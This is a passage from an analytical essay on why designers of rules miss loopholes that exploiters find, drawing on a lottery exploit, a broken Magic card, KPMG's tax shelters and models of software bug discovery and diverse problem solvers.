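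Officials had a reason to be pleased, because the lottery took a share of every ticket it sold, including Selbee's, and so earned more from the exploit. The exploit cost other players money, since the money that rolled down came from people who had bought losing tickets in earlier weeks. UPI (2012) reported that Sullivan concluded that no official had benefited personally and that ordinary players still had a fair chance of winning, and that he recommended no further action. But Grossman, who closed the game that year, apologized to the public for the special opportunities the syndicates had enjoyed.

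Cash WinFall's designers therefore missed the loophole only until 2005. After that, they knew about it and left it open, as officials sometimes do in tax law, so the game's survival is not evidence of how well they could search for loopholes.

### A card that nobody tested

The makers of Magic: The Gathering face a harder search problem than the lottery's designers did. Players of this trading card game build decks from thousands of cards, and every new card can combine with all the old ones. If there are 20,000 cards, one more creates 20,000 new pairs and about 200 million new groups of three. The designers can't test all of these combinations before the card goes on sale.

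Players greatly outnumber testers. If 20 testers each play ten games a day for 50 working days, they play at most 10,000 games in total, and fewer if they play one another. If 100,000 customers pair off for one game each on the day a set comes out, they play 50,000 games that day. Customers also have different tastes and own different cards, and tournament players compete for prize money.

Wizards of the Coast, the game's publisher, released the card Nadu, Winged Wisdom in June 2024 in the set Modern Horizons 3. When a player with Nadu on the table targets one of their own creatures with a spell or ability, they get an extra card, up to twice a turn for each creature. That limit looks safe if players have to spend resources each time they target a creature. But a much older card, Shuko, is a piece of equipment that a player can move from creature to creature without spending any. Together,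 the two cards could let a player draw their entire deck.

Players found the combination almost at once. In Wizards of the Coast's *On Banning Nadu, Winged Wisdom in Modern*, the set's lead designer, Michael Majors, calls the card "a design mistake" and says the community spotted the problem during preview season, when Wizards shows new cards to the public before their release. Since players found it by reading the card, before most of them could have owned it, the number of games they played afterward can't explain the discovery, though the number of people who read the card might.

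Majors also explains that an earlier version of Nadu let its owner play other cards at unusual times. According to Cards Realm, a Magic news site, the designers worried that this would be too strong in Commander, a popular format that is usually more casual than tournament Magic. They replaced the ability too late to play any test games with the final version, and the new text caused the problem. Magic Untapped's *Nadu, Winged Wisdom* quotes Majors as saying that he and the last colleagues to look at the card missed the interaction with free abilities.

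Haste is enough to explain why the designers missed this flaw. Suppose that each person who reads the card has a 1 in 20 chance of noticing the problem. Ten reviewers would all miss it about 60% of the time, while at least one of a thousand players reading the previews would almost certainly see it. But a hundred attempts inside the company would also have found it more than 99% of the time. For a flaw this easy to find, the designers needed only an ordinary amount of testing, which the late change had ruled out. MTG Rocks, another Magic site, compares Nadu with Skullclamp, an older card that the designers also changed at the last moment and made far too strong.

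The number of players and their incentives mattered more after the release. The first Nadu decks were often fragile, and Majors writes that the card seemed strong but not clearly worth banning. Then professional players preparing for the Pro Tour, a major tournament in Amsterdam in late June, removed a card that earlier versions had relied on and worked out how to handle almost any situation. Nadu decks won 59% of their games there and took five of the top eight places. The basic trick had been public for weeks, but skilled players with a lot to gain had to work on it before anyone discovered how good it was. Wizards banned the card on August 26.

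Some players blamed the company for designing with Commander in mind. Mark Rosewater, the game's head designer, replied that only a few cards in any set are likely to matter in tournaments, so it makes sense to consider how the others will work in casual play. Wargamer quotes him as saying that this "is not what broke the card." His approach is a reasonable way to divide limited testing time, but it relies on the designers guessing correctly which cards tournament players will want, and they never meant Nadu for tournament play.

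### Rules that held leave no story

All these cases became famous because somebody found an exploit. Writers rarely cover a lottery game that ran for ten years without a profitable ticket, or a card that worried testers but that players ignored. If writers collect only the failures, designers will always seem to be losing. We can't tell from these three failures how often designers miss exploits, because they could come from ten sets of rules or ten thousand.

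Designers' successes are even harder to see. When testers find a broken card, designers change it before release, and players never hear about it. Suppose one company catches 99 of its 100 broken cards before release, while another has only one broken card and misses it. The first company's coverage is 99% and the second's is zero, but the public learns of one broken card from each.

Lenat openly acknowledged a version of this problem in his own work. He tried Eurisko on several subjects besides Traveller. In elementary mathematics, it devised no powerful new rules of thumb specific to the subject. He thought this might be because so many great minds had already worked there. He recommended using such programs in areas people had explored little, and said Traveller's immense space of possible fleets was one reason it had suited Eurisko. Because the tournament shows what automated search can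 find in favorable conditions, it is a poor guide to what such search finds on average.

Exploits that stay secret cause an error in the other direction, because they make designers look better than they are. Cash WinFall's rules seemed to most of the public to have held until the newspaper stories of 2011, but by then people had been profiting from the game for six years. No one knows how far this error offsets the missing successes.

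A fair sample would have to start with a list of rules chosen without knowing which had failed, such as every lottery game that US states launched in a particular decade. Researchers would then check each game in the same way, whether or not it had been in the news. This should be fairly easy for lotteries, because past sales and prizes are enough to calculate what a ticket was worth in each drawing. The calculation would reveal profitable weeks even if nobody took advantage of them. The sample would also need to be large, because if researchers checked 100 games and found no exploits, the true share of exploitable games could still be about 3%.

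Besides counting failures, researchers measuring the gap between designers and exploiters would need to know how many people tested each rule and for how long, which flaws they fixed before release, how many people later used the rule, and what an exploit was worth to them. With such records from Wizards of the Coast, they could also check whether broken cards result more from rushed changes or from the large number of players, by comparing cards that had gone through full testing with cards that the designers changed afterward. If players broke both kinds about equally often, testing was preventing little and the number of players would be the better explanation. If nearly all the broken cards had late changes, the company could solve most of its problem by refusing to print untested text.

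## 1990s to 2013: tax shelters and the rules written against them

Companies seldom let outsiders see how they look for loopholes, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed the records of KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms in the United States, in an investigation that began in 2002. *U.S. Tax Shelter Industry* (2003), a report by the subcommittee's Democratic staff, follows four of the firm's tax shelters from first idea to last sale. The staff used "tax shelter" to mean a complex transaction that has no purpose except to reduce tax and does so in a way Congress never intended.

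### KPMG's idea bank

In 1997, KPMG set up a Tax Innovation Center to collect new product ideas from its tax staff. The Center had about a dozen full-time employees, while the tax practice had more than 10,300 professionals and earned about $1.2 billion a year. Anyone with an idea filled in a form explaining how it would save tax, who would typically buy it and what KPMG could charge. The Center's goal for 2001 was 150 new ideas. By the end of May, 12 specialist groups had supplied 122, and the Center expected 38 more. Some of the firm's products were ordinary tax planning, so these ideas may not all have been loopholes.

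Six or more specialists then met to judge whether an idea would work and earn enough. Technical experts in Washington checked it against the law, and a separate department assessed the risk to the firm and gave final approval. The whole review could take six months or more. KPMG's policy was to sell only products with a better than even chance of surviving a challenge by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a stricter standard than the one-in-three chance the accountants' professional body accepted. But the department that gave final approval had fewer than ten people working on tax until 2002.

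The approval of a product called BLIPS shows how well these checks worked. BLIPS produced paper losses that a buyer could deduct from real income. To create a loss of about $20 million, the buyer put $1.4 million into a shell company, which borrowed $50 million from a bank at a deliberately high interest rate, such as 16%. In return for the high rate, the bank paid the company a premium of another $20 million up front. A partnership took over the debt and repaid both the loan and the premium within about six months. The buyer then claimed that the premium counted as money he had invested in the partnership, but that the duty to repay it did not reduce that investment. So when he left the partnership, he appeared to have lost $20 million.

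Mark Watson, the KPMG expert responsible for reviewing BLIPS, objected in May 1999 that buyers had only a remote chance of a pre-tax profit. The head of the tax practice complained that the delay was the opposite of "speed to market". Watson told his colleagues that he didn't like the product but could reluctantly live with it, and KPMG approved it that month. In July, he calculated that the planned currency trades would need to return 240% a year to break even, but his superiors went ahead.

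KPMG sold the four products as follows, according to its own figures, which may understate the fees.

| Product | On sale | Buyers | KPMG's fees | IRS notice against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIP | 1996–1999 | 80 people | $17 million | August 2001 |
| OPIS | 1998–1999 | 111 people | $28 million | August 2001 |
| BLIPS | October 1999–October 2000 | 186 people | $53 million | September 2000 |
| SC2 | March 2000–September 2001 | 58 companies | $26 million | April 2004 |

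BLIPS buyers claimed losses of $4.4 billion. According to records for 169 of them, they reduced their federal taxes by $1.4 billion, about $26 for every dollar KPMG earned from the product. Calvin Johnson, a law professor who studied BLIPS and SC2 for the subcommittee, concluded in *Public Accountants and the Tax Shelter Industry* (2003) that the industry had done real damage to the tax system. He was not entirely disinterested later on, because he agreed to serve as an expert for buyers trying to recover their costs.

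In the basic model, someone like a driver on Market Street has to think of a trick, or at least hear about it, before using it. Selling loopholes removes that limit. KPMG's clients didn't have to come up with SC2 themselves, because its telemarketers in Fort Wayne, Indiana, phoned thousands of companies about it. The Senate staff concluded that many buyers would not have used a shelter if nobody had approached them. One successful search attempt can therefore cost the government as much as hundreds of separate discoveries.

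KPMG denied promoting tax shelters and said it advised clients individually. By the November 2003 hearings, the firm had stopped offering all four products and said it had substantially improved its procedures, according to Accounting Today's *KPMG on Hot Seat at Tax Shelter Hearing* (2003).

### How SC2 combined harmless rules

SC2 was a tax shelter for owners of S corporations. An S corporation generally pays no income tax itself. Instead, its shareholders pay tax on its profits in proportion to their shares, whether or not the company distributes the profits. SC2 also depended on several other rules, which the IRS's *Notice 2004-30* (2004) and the later court case identify.

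| Rule | Use in SC2 |
|---|---|
| Shareholders are taxable on profits in proportion to their shares | Whoever holds 90% of the shares is taxable on 90% of the profits |
| Certain tax-exempt organizations may own S corporation shares | The owner can give the shares to one of them |
| Some of these organizations owe no tax on unrelated business income | Nobody pays tax on the 90% |
| An S corporation may issue shares without votes | The owner gives away 90% of the shares and keeps control |
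| Some options to buy shares don't count as a forbidden second class of stock | The owner can make the organization's stake nearly worthless if it won't sell |

Suppose an owner's company earns $3 million a year. It has 100 voting shares and issues 900 non-voting shares, which he gives to a tax-exempt pension plan. The plan now owns 90% of the company, so $2.7 million of each year's profits counts as the plan's income and only $300,000 as his. But the company has resolved not to pay out any profits, so the money stays in the company. After three years, the company buys the 900 shares back for $100,000. The owner now owns the whole company again, including about $8 million of profits on which nobody has paid tax.

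Without SC2, he would owe $3.6 million on three years of profits at a 40% tax rate. With it, he pays $360,000 on his 10% share. KPMG advised that he could later take out the other $8 million as a capital gain, which would cost him $1.6 million at a 20% rate. He saves $1.64 million before KPMG's fee, which started at $500,000, and postpones most of the tax he still owes. The plan receives $100,000 of the $8.1 million in profits attributed to it.

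The plan could prevent this by keeping its shares, so the owner also holds warrants, options to buy new shares from the company. If he uses warrants for 7,000 shares, the plan's stake falls from 90% to about 11%. The warrants also help explain why an appraiser would value 90% of a profitable company at only $100,000.

Each of these rules makes sense alone. Taxing shareholders on profits that stay in the company, for example, stops them from delaying tax by leaving the money there. But Congress had let exempt organizations own S corporation shares only since 1998, and the new rule combined with older ones as the Magic card Nadu combined with Shuko. To find the loophole in advance, someone checking the change would have had to imagine a shareholder who was content to own 90% of a company and receive almost none of its profits. Ordinary investors would never agree to that, but a pension plan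 that had paid nothing for the shares might.

The Schott family, who owned a California housing company, used SC2 on a much larger scale. In July 2000, they gave 900 of the company's 1,000 shares to a Los Angeles city pension plan. Judge Alsup (2012), in *Santa Clara Valley Housing Group, Inc. v. United States*, writes that the company reported more than $114 million of income over the next four years and attributed over $100 million of it to the plan. The plan then sold the shares back for $1,645,002. It had also received $202,500 in distributions, according to a case summary from the charity ADRA, so in total it received less than 2% of the income attributed to it. The IRS later identified dozens of similar transactions.

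### Rare transactions become common ones

David Weisbach, a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave a general explanation for schemes like this in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). He compared rules, which settle in advance how the law treats a transaction, with standards, which leave more of that decision until a case comes up. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply. The usual advice is therefore to write precise rules for common situations, where frequent use justifies the work, and to spend little effort on rare ones.

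Weisbach argued that this advice fails in tax law because taxpayers can choose which situation they are in. When rules are precise, they and their advisers search the whole code for the most favorable treatment and rearrange their affairs to qualify for it. A rare transaction therefore becomes common if the rule for it is too generous.

Suppose ten business owners a year would give shares to a pension plan for ordinary reasons, and the rules undertax each gift by $1 million. A drafter who looks at past behavior will expect the flaw to cost the government $10 million a year and may reasonably leave it alone. But KPMG's list of possible SC2 buyers grew to 3,184 corporations. If all of them had bought it, the flaw would have cost about $3.2 billion.

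Drafters who rely on precise rules therefore have to write them for rare transactions too, which makes the code longer and gives taxpayers more rules to combine. Weisbach concluded that a broad anti-abuse standard can make tax law simpler, even though standards are vaguer than rules, because drafters no longer have to perfect provisions that hardly anyone uses.

### When it is rational to stop looking

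Rule designers can miss a loophole without making a mistake. In *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (2009), the economist Jean Tirole modeled a buyer and a seller who have a workable design for a product but may have overlooked a better one. Thinking longer before they sign makes them more likely to find it, but takes time and money. If they miss it, they may have to renegotiate later, when the seller can demand a high price for the change. A sensible buyer stops thinking when the expected benefit no longer justifies the time and money, knowing the contract may have gaps.

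Tirole also showed that the parties may think too much. They look for gaps partly to stop the other side from profiting from them. Whoever looks benefits, but mostly by keeping money that would have gone to the other party, and the effort spent looking reduces what the two gain together.

The same reasoning applies to search attempts in the basic model. Suppose a drafter suspects a loophole with a hit rate of 1/1,000, and each search attempt costs $10,000 in experts' time. If the loophole would cost the government $5 million, the first attempt is worth only $5,000, and the drafter should not start. If it would cost $1.4 billion, as BLIPS did, the drafter should make about 4,900 attempts before the expected benefit of another falls below $10,000. Designers who judge the stakes by how people behave now, before anyone has a reason to exploit the rule, will therefore stop much too early.

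The buyer in Tirole's model pays for what he overlooks, but legislators mostly don't, which gives them another reason to stop looking for loopholes early. They can also amend a law later without taxpayers' consent. If amendments were quick, it would often be cheaper to let taxpayers find the loopholes and then close them. But KPMG started selling one tax shelter in 1996, and the IRS didn't issue a notice against it until 2001.

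### Loopholes that fail

Counting the loopholes that exploiters find would exaggerate their advantage, because some turn out not to work. The IRS disallowed the BLIPS losses because they reflected no real economic loss, and it made buyers of FLIP, OPIS and BLIPS pay back taxes, interest and penalties. More than a dozen of those buyers had sued KPMG by late 2003. In 2005, KPMG admitted wrongdoing over its shelters and agreed to pay $456 million, more than three times its reported fees from the four products.

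The one-against-all asymmetry can even work in the government's favor in court. The Schotts paid what the IRS demanded and sued for a refund. Alsup set out the government's three arguments against them: that the pension plan had never really owned the shares, that the whole transaction was a sham with no effect except on tax, or that the warrants were a second class of stock, which would have ended the company's special tax treatment. Both sides agreed that these arguments contradicted one another, but courts allow the IRS to argue inconsistently. The Schotts therefore had to defeat all three to win their refund.

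Even so, the wording of the rules gave the family some protection. In 2011, Judge Jeremy Fogel ruled that the warrants were a second class of stock, since their only purpose was to protect the family's ownership. Four months later, in *Santa Clara Valley Housing Group, Inc. v. United States*, Fogel (2012) partly reversed himself. Under a safe harbor in the regulations, an option would "in no event" count as a second class of stock if its price was at least 90% of the shares' market value. Fogel left a jury to decide whether the Schotts' price was high enough, even though he had already found that the warrants had no legitimate business reason.

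Some commentators thought the judge had focused on too small a part of the scheme. The Tax Adviser's *Santa Clara Valley Housing Group* (2012) argued that the entire arrangement was a second class of stock, regardless of how the warrants were viewed.

A shelter can also be worth buying when it will probably fail. Take a BLIPS buyer who pays $1.4 million to avoid $8 million in tax. If he is caught and loses, he owes the $8 million he would have owed anyway, plus a 20% penalty of $1.6 million. Ignoring interest, he breaks even if he has a 31% chance of keeping the $8 million. KPMG told customers that its opinion letters would protect them from certain penalties. Without the 20% penalty, the break-even chance falls to 17.5%.

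That chance includes the chance of never being caught, which was high. In 2002, the IRS audited just 0.39% of returns from partnerships and similar entities, the kind that both BLIPS and SC2 used. So a loophole that a court would reject can cost the government nearly as much as one that works, as long as nobody examines it.

### Anti-abuse standards

An anti-abuse standard is a broad provision that lets a court or agency disregard actions that follow a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. It is useful because it can apply to loopholes that no designer thought of, even those that designers would never find. American courts had used such doctrines since the 1930s, and in 2010 Congress wrote one of them, economic substance, into the tax code. Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must pass two tests, both of which BLIPS would probably fail. It must meaningfully change the taxpayer's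 economic position, apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax.

The 2010 law also raised the penalty for failing them to 40% for undisclosed transactions, and taxpayers can no longer avoid it by showing that they relied on an adviser in good faith. In the example above, this raises the break-even chance from 31% to 41%, or from 17.5% to 41% if the buyer had expected his opinion letter to protect him from the penalty. That is enough to put off some buyers, though someone confident of avoiding an audit would still go ahead.

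The United Kingdom adopted a general anti-abuse rule in 2013. Under it, a scheme is abusive only if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before applying the rule. The panel didn't publish its first opinion until 2017, on a company that had rewarded its staff in gold. Such light use could mean that the rule deters the worst schemes or that it is too narrow to matter much.

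Standards also create uncertainty for people who aren't avoiding tax. Many ordinary S corporations issue warrants, and the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Recent Decision Treats Warrants as a Second Class of Stock* (2011) warned that the 2011 ruling against the Schotts had made the law less clear for them. It called the ruling an example of bad facts making bad law. The ruling applied a fairly detailed regulation, and a vaguer provision could create uncertainty about many more transactions. Resolving that uncertainty also takes time. Twelve years after the Schotts gave away their shares, they and the government were still preparing for trial. Theirs was the first SC2 case to reach a federal district court, according to a 2010 filing with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

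Standards also tend to favor the government. Courts generally allow the IRS to look past a transaction's legal form to its substance, but hold taxpayers to the form they chose, even when another form would describe the transaction equally well and reduce their tax.

### Disclosure duties

A disclosure duty makes exploiters report what they find. In effect, it gives designers the results of other people's searches, although only once a scheme is ready for sale. (The automated checks on draft tax law that researchers have tried since 2022 are meant to find flaws before a law takes effect.)

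The United States already had such a duty in the 1990s, and KPMG ignored it. In May 1998, one of its tax professionals advised the firm not to register OPIS with the IRS, even if the law required it. He estimated that an average sale would bring in $360,000 in fees and risk a penalty of at most $31,000. He added that the IRS hardly enforced the requirement and that competitors weren't registering their products, so complying would put KPMG at a severe disadvantage. Other senior staff disagreed, but the head of the tax practice decided not to register. By 2003, KPMG had more than 500 active tax products and had never registered one.

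From 2000, the IRS relied increasingly on notices that identified particular schemes as "listed transactions". Taxpayers who use a listed scheme must disclose it on their returns, and promoters must keep lists of their customers, as the IRS explained when it listed the SC2 scheme. By April 2004, the IRS had listed more than 30 transactions, according to Mondaq's *The Nuts and Bolts of Complying with the Tax Shelter Regulations*.

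Listing seems to have worked for BLIPS, since KPMG stopped selling it soon after the notice came out. The notices for the other three products came too late to prevent sales, but they helped the IRS pursue past buyers. Listing also didn't permanently end use of the idea behind SC2. An unofficial transcript of the IRS's *Determination Letter 202238010* (2022) describes a charity that lost its tax exemption after taking part in transactions that the agency considered the same as SC2 or substantially similar to it.

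Since 2004, the UK has required promoters to report many tax avoidance schemes, generally within days of offering them, which gives the government a chance to change the law before a scheme spreads. These reports helped the government close some schemes sooner, but promoters evidently still thought it worthwhile to look for new ones. In 2012 the National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog, found that promoters had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years.

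### Loopholes that designers leave open

Some apparent loopholes exist because legislators want them or officials tolerate them. The Senate investigators excluded tax breaks that Congress had enacted deliberately, such as the credit for low-income housing. Deliberate tax breaks can be hard to distinguish from loopholes, though. Kahn and Lehman (1992), in *Tax Expenditure Budgets*, argue that there is no single correct standard of income taxation, so calling a provision a departure from proper taxation is a moral judgment about competing values. Defining a loophole is difficult for a similar reason, because the definition depends on a rule's purpose, and the legislators who voted for a tax law may have had several purposes.

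The US government knowingly tolerated a loophole in its "check-the-box" regulations. Since 1997, these regulations have let many businesses choose whether US tax law treats a subsidiary as a separate company. Multinational companies soon used this choice to make payments between their foreign subsidiaries invisible for US tax purposes. The Treasury announced in January 1998 that it would stop the practice, but companies and members of Congress objected, and it withdrew the plan within months. In 2006, Congress passed a law that had much the same effect as the loophole. The designers overlooked the loophole for about a year, and after that it survived for political reasons.

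The IRS was probably slow both to discover SC2 and to act on it. An internal KPMG e-mail shows that the agency was asking about the product by April 2002, two years after sales began, but didn't list it for another two years.

### Kane's cycle of regulation and avoidance

Since the late 1970s, the economist Edward Kane had been describing a cycle in banking of patched rules and new loopholes, which he called the regulatory dialectic. His main example was the legal limit on the interest that American banks could pay depositors. When inflation pushed market rates above the limit in the 1970s, banks competed with gifts and free services instead. New money market funds, which the limit didn't cover, attracted savers by paying market rates. Kane expected regulated firms to adapt faster than their regulators, and less regulated newcomers to adapt even faster.

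KPMG's products fit this account well. After the firm's reviewers decided it should stop selling FLIP, a KPMG professional and a former colleague spent about six weeks redesigning it as OPIS, which was on sale by the autumn of 1998. The IRS didn't act against either product until August 2001, by which time KPMG had also sold and withdrawn their successor, BLIPS. AI search of tax law might cut those six weeks to days, but it wouldn't by itself speed up the IRS's response.

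Kane's account also puts less weight on what designers overlook. Avoiding a limit on interest rates becomes more valuable as market rates rise above it, so firms will search harder for ways around it and pay more to use the ones they already know. Closing one loophole does not reduce the reward for finding another. In 1980, Congress voted to phase out the limits on deposit interest, which would remove the reason to avoid them.

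## 1999 to 2017: software security measures the gap

Software companies have better records of bugs than anyone has of loopholes in the US tax code. They can count the bugs that people report, log the hours of testing behind them, and run the program again to confirm that a bug is real. Nobody knows how many loopholes the tax code contains, or how many hours of searching it takes to find one. In the 1990s, computer scientists used the software records to work out how far a defender with huge resources can still lag behind an attacker with almost none.

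### One attacker against ten million hours

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gave the best-known calculation. He imagined two people testing Windows 2000. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer. Brian works for the army and has to find the bugs before Paddy does. Anderson supposed that Windows had a million bugs, and that each took an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours a year.

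Call the number of bugs B and the average testing time needed to find any particular one M. Someone who tests for h hours, where h is much smaller than M, finds about B × h / M bugs. Paddy's total for the year is therefore

1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1.

The same formula gives Brian about 10,000. If H is Brian's testing time, the chance that his 10,000 bugs include Paddy's is

1 − exp(−H/M) = 1 − exp(−0.01), or about 1%.

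This is the basic model again. Each hour is a search attempt with a hit rate of one in a billion. Brian finds 10,000 times as many bugs as Paddy, but he has a 99% chance of missing the one that Paddy found.

Anderson gives Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance of finding Paddy's. Those answers would be right if Brian had 100 million hours, so one of the figures seems to be off by a factor of ten. Correcting it strengthens the argument. Anderson wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, but the stated inputs give him only a 9.5% chance by then. Paddy will have found about nine more bugs by that time, and the chance that Brian knows all ten is less than one in ten billion. Brian would have to test for about 300 years to have a 95% chance of finding one particular bug.

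Brian would also have trouble getting Microsoft to fix the bugs he found. Ten thousand bugs a year is 27 reports a day, and Anderson joked that the company would start filtering out Brian's messages.

### Why failures persist after long testing

Anderson's example treats every bug as equally hard to find, but real bugs vary enormously. Brady, Anderson and Ball had already worked out the consequences in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999). They started from a review of bug reports from IBM's mainframe operating systems, which had found that after t tests the failure rate of a large system falls only in proportion to 1/t. Ten times as much testing therefore leaves a tenth of the failures. This was puzzling because the chance that a single bug survives t random tests shrinks exponentially, so a program with only a few bugs should quickly become reliable, with almost no failures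 left after that much extra testing.

The explanation is that a large program contains bugs ranging from easy to very hard to find. For example, a program might have 60 bugs. Ten each cause a failure in one test out of 10, another ten in one out of 100, and so on, down to ten that each cause a failure in one out of a million. The programmers fix every bug that a test reveals.

| Tests so far | Bugs left, on average | Chance that the next test fails |
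|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43 | 1 in 21 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 1 in 210 |
| 10,000 | 23 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 100,000 | 13 | 1 in 22,000 |

After 1,000 tests, the programmers have removed nearly all the bugs that cause a failure more often than once in 1,000 tests, and much rarer bugs hardly ever show up, so most remaining failures come from bugs with hit rates near 1/1,000. After 10,000 tests, most come from bugs with hit rates near 1/10,000. Each tenfold increase in testing removes only about ten more bugs. Brady and colleagues showed that, under fairly general assumptions, a large system's reliability can't grow faster than this. This limit fits engineers' rule of thumb that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing before anyone can expect it to run for 10,000 hours without failing.

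The low failure rate in the last row holds only for people who use the program the way the testers did. Brady and colleagues proved what they called a version of Murphy's law, that debugging removes the fewest bugs needed for the program to pass its tests. If testers concentrate on a tenth of a uniform program, that part becomes as reliable as if they had spread ten times as many tests over the whole program, but the rest doesn't improve. In their experience, a debugging team makes rapid progress and then stalls, but a new tester who takes over the "tested" software often finds important bugs quickly. They recommended having different people test the program in parallel instead of one after another, because each would then be working where bugs were still easy to find.

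A new kind of user is in effect a new tester. If the Market Street council hears of no abuses in the first year, it has learned something about commuters and shoppers but almost nothing about advertising firms that haven't yet noticed the street.

Rarely used code causes a related problem because it also seldom gets tested. On average, a rarely used component therefore contributes as much to the failure rate as one in constant use. That is tolerable while the component stays rarely used, but an attacker can run it on purpose, just as KPMG's clients arranged transactions that had previously been rare.

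### What could help the defender

Brian does somewhat better if some bugs are harder to find than others, because Paddy will mostly find easy bugs that Brian has already found. Suppose the million bugs range from ones that turn up once in a million hours to ones that turn up once in a trillion, spread evenly across the orders of magnitude. In a year, Paddy would find about 72 bugs, and Brian would already have found about 65 of them. That overlap is much larger than the 1% in Anderson's version, but Paddy could still attack using the other seven.

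Anderson also considered whether the defender would do better if only 1% of the bugs mattered for security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers, or contacts who would trade information with him, to find one useful bug a year. But Brian's chance of knowing that bug would still be 1%, and he would still be using 100 times as many hours as Paddy's whole group.

A single fix might also remove many bugs at once. If half of the bugs are stack overflows, in which a program writes more data to a section of memory than that section can hold, an improved compiler might eliminate all of that half. Such a fix removes even bugs that Brian never found, and an anti-abuse standard in tax law is attractive for the same reason. But removing half the bugs only doubles the time Paddy needs to find one, so a defender needs fixes that cover nearly every type of bug.

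The most effective remedy is to make the security-critical part of the system small. Suppose it is a thousandth of the program, with 1,000 of the million bugs, and that both men test only that part. Each bug in it now turns up once in a million hours instead of once in a billion. Paddy still finds about one a year, but Brian's extra hours, which were nearly useless against the whole program, now give him a chance of 1 − exp(−10), or more than 99.99%, of having found it too. The equivalent for a rule designer is a short rule with few exceptions and few links to other rules.

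Anderson doubted that software companies would take this route soon, because a minimal secure core would make applications harder to write, and an operating system needs outside developers to write them. He also thought it was rational for companies to release insecure products early, since in many software markets the first company to attract users keeps them. Some of the gap between attackers and defenders therefore comes from commercial decisions and would remain even if defenders were better at searching.

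Even people on Brian's side may not want the bugs fixed. Anderson described a US intelligence agency that finds a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping it secret would let the agency spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. If the agency kept it secret, its testing hours would help the attack even though they were counted as defense.

### Diverse groups of searchers

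If new testers find bugs that earlier ones missed, a defender should benefit from choosing testers who differ from one another. The most famous mathematical support for this idea is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). By diversity they meant differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it. The University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explained that they didn't necessarily mean differences in race, gender, age or life experience.

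Their theorem concerns a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and exactly one best solution. A problem solver can start from any solution and stops at one that is at least as good. On Market Street, the solutions could be ways to park all day, valued by how little trouble they cause the driver. A commuter might start by feeding coins into a distant garage's meter, switch to moving her car along the street every two hours, and then find nothing better. A delivery driver who starts from her solution might see that with a box of stock on the back seat, she wouldn't have to move the car.

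Hong and Page assumed that no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point, that every other solution has at least one solver that can improve on it, and that one solver is better on average than all the others. Members of a group take turns improving on one another's solutions. A second copy of a solver adds nothing, because it gets stuck in the same places. They proved that if solvers are drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, then for some group sizes a random group will outperform an equally large group of the best solvers from a larger random draw.

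The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that this result is much less impressive than it sounds. She illustrated the proof with a pool of six solvers, one for each face of a die. A random group picked by 50 throws will almost certainly include all six. Ten thousand throws will include the best solver far more than 50 times, so the "best 50" are 50 copies of that solver. The proof assumes that the six together always reach the best solution and that the best one alone does not. The random group therefore wins only because it includes every solver, while the other group is one solver repeated 50 times. Real hiring doesn't involve this choice, because an employer can't fill 50 jobs with copies of one person.

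Thompson also found an error in Hong and Page's theorem. Suppose there are four solutions with values 1, 2, 2 and 3. One solver gets stuck at either of the two solutions worth 2, another moves from the first to the second, and a third moves from the second to the first. All of the theorem's assumptions hold, but a group that starts at either of these solutions will move back and forth between them and never reach the best one. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes the theorem.

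Hong and Page had also run a simulation in which ten randomly chosen solvers beat the ten best from a pool of 6,840. Thompson reproduced this result but disputed that diversity caused it. One of her random groups scored 131 out of 135 on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, while the ten best solvers scored 120. But when she picked groups with the maximum score, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation demonstrated the well-known benefits of randomness in algorithms.

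A reply, *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), called her criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though it accepted that her discussion of randomness was valuable. The four-solution example seems correct, since anyone can check it by hand, but the repair it requires is small. The more serious doubt is how far the model applies. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarizes research finding that ability tends to matter more on difficult technical problems.

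The argument about loopholes requires much less than Hong and Page claimed, only that some people have a chance of seeing a loophole that others would never see, however long they searched. Designers can't take reassurance from the theorem either, because it assumes that whenever the group hasn't reached the best solution, some member will find a better one, which isn't true of four officials who all think about commuters.

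The model in *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, 2023) is closer to what designers have to do. It gives each person a separate probability of success with each of several methods, so capable people no longer have to be identical. The paper then adapts the model to defenders who must stop every line of attack open to an intruder.

Suppose there are 20 possible kinds of loophole and a team of two people looking for them. Each person knows ten kinds and has a 70% chance of spotting any one of those, but no chance of spotting the rest. If both know the same ten, the team has a 91% chance of spotting each of those and no chance of spotting the other ten. If they know different kinds, the team has a 70% chance of spotting each of the 20. The table applies the model's formulas to this team, first as exploiters, who need to find one loophole, and then as designers, who need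 to find them all.

| Kinds of loophole in the rule | Exploiters, same knowledge | Exploiters, different knowledge | Designers, same knowledge | Designers, different knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 70% | 46% | 70% |
| 2 | 71% | 91% | 20% | 49% |
| 5 | 97% | 99.8% | 1% | 17% |

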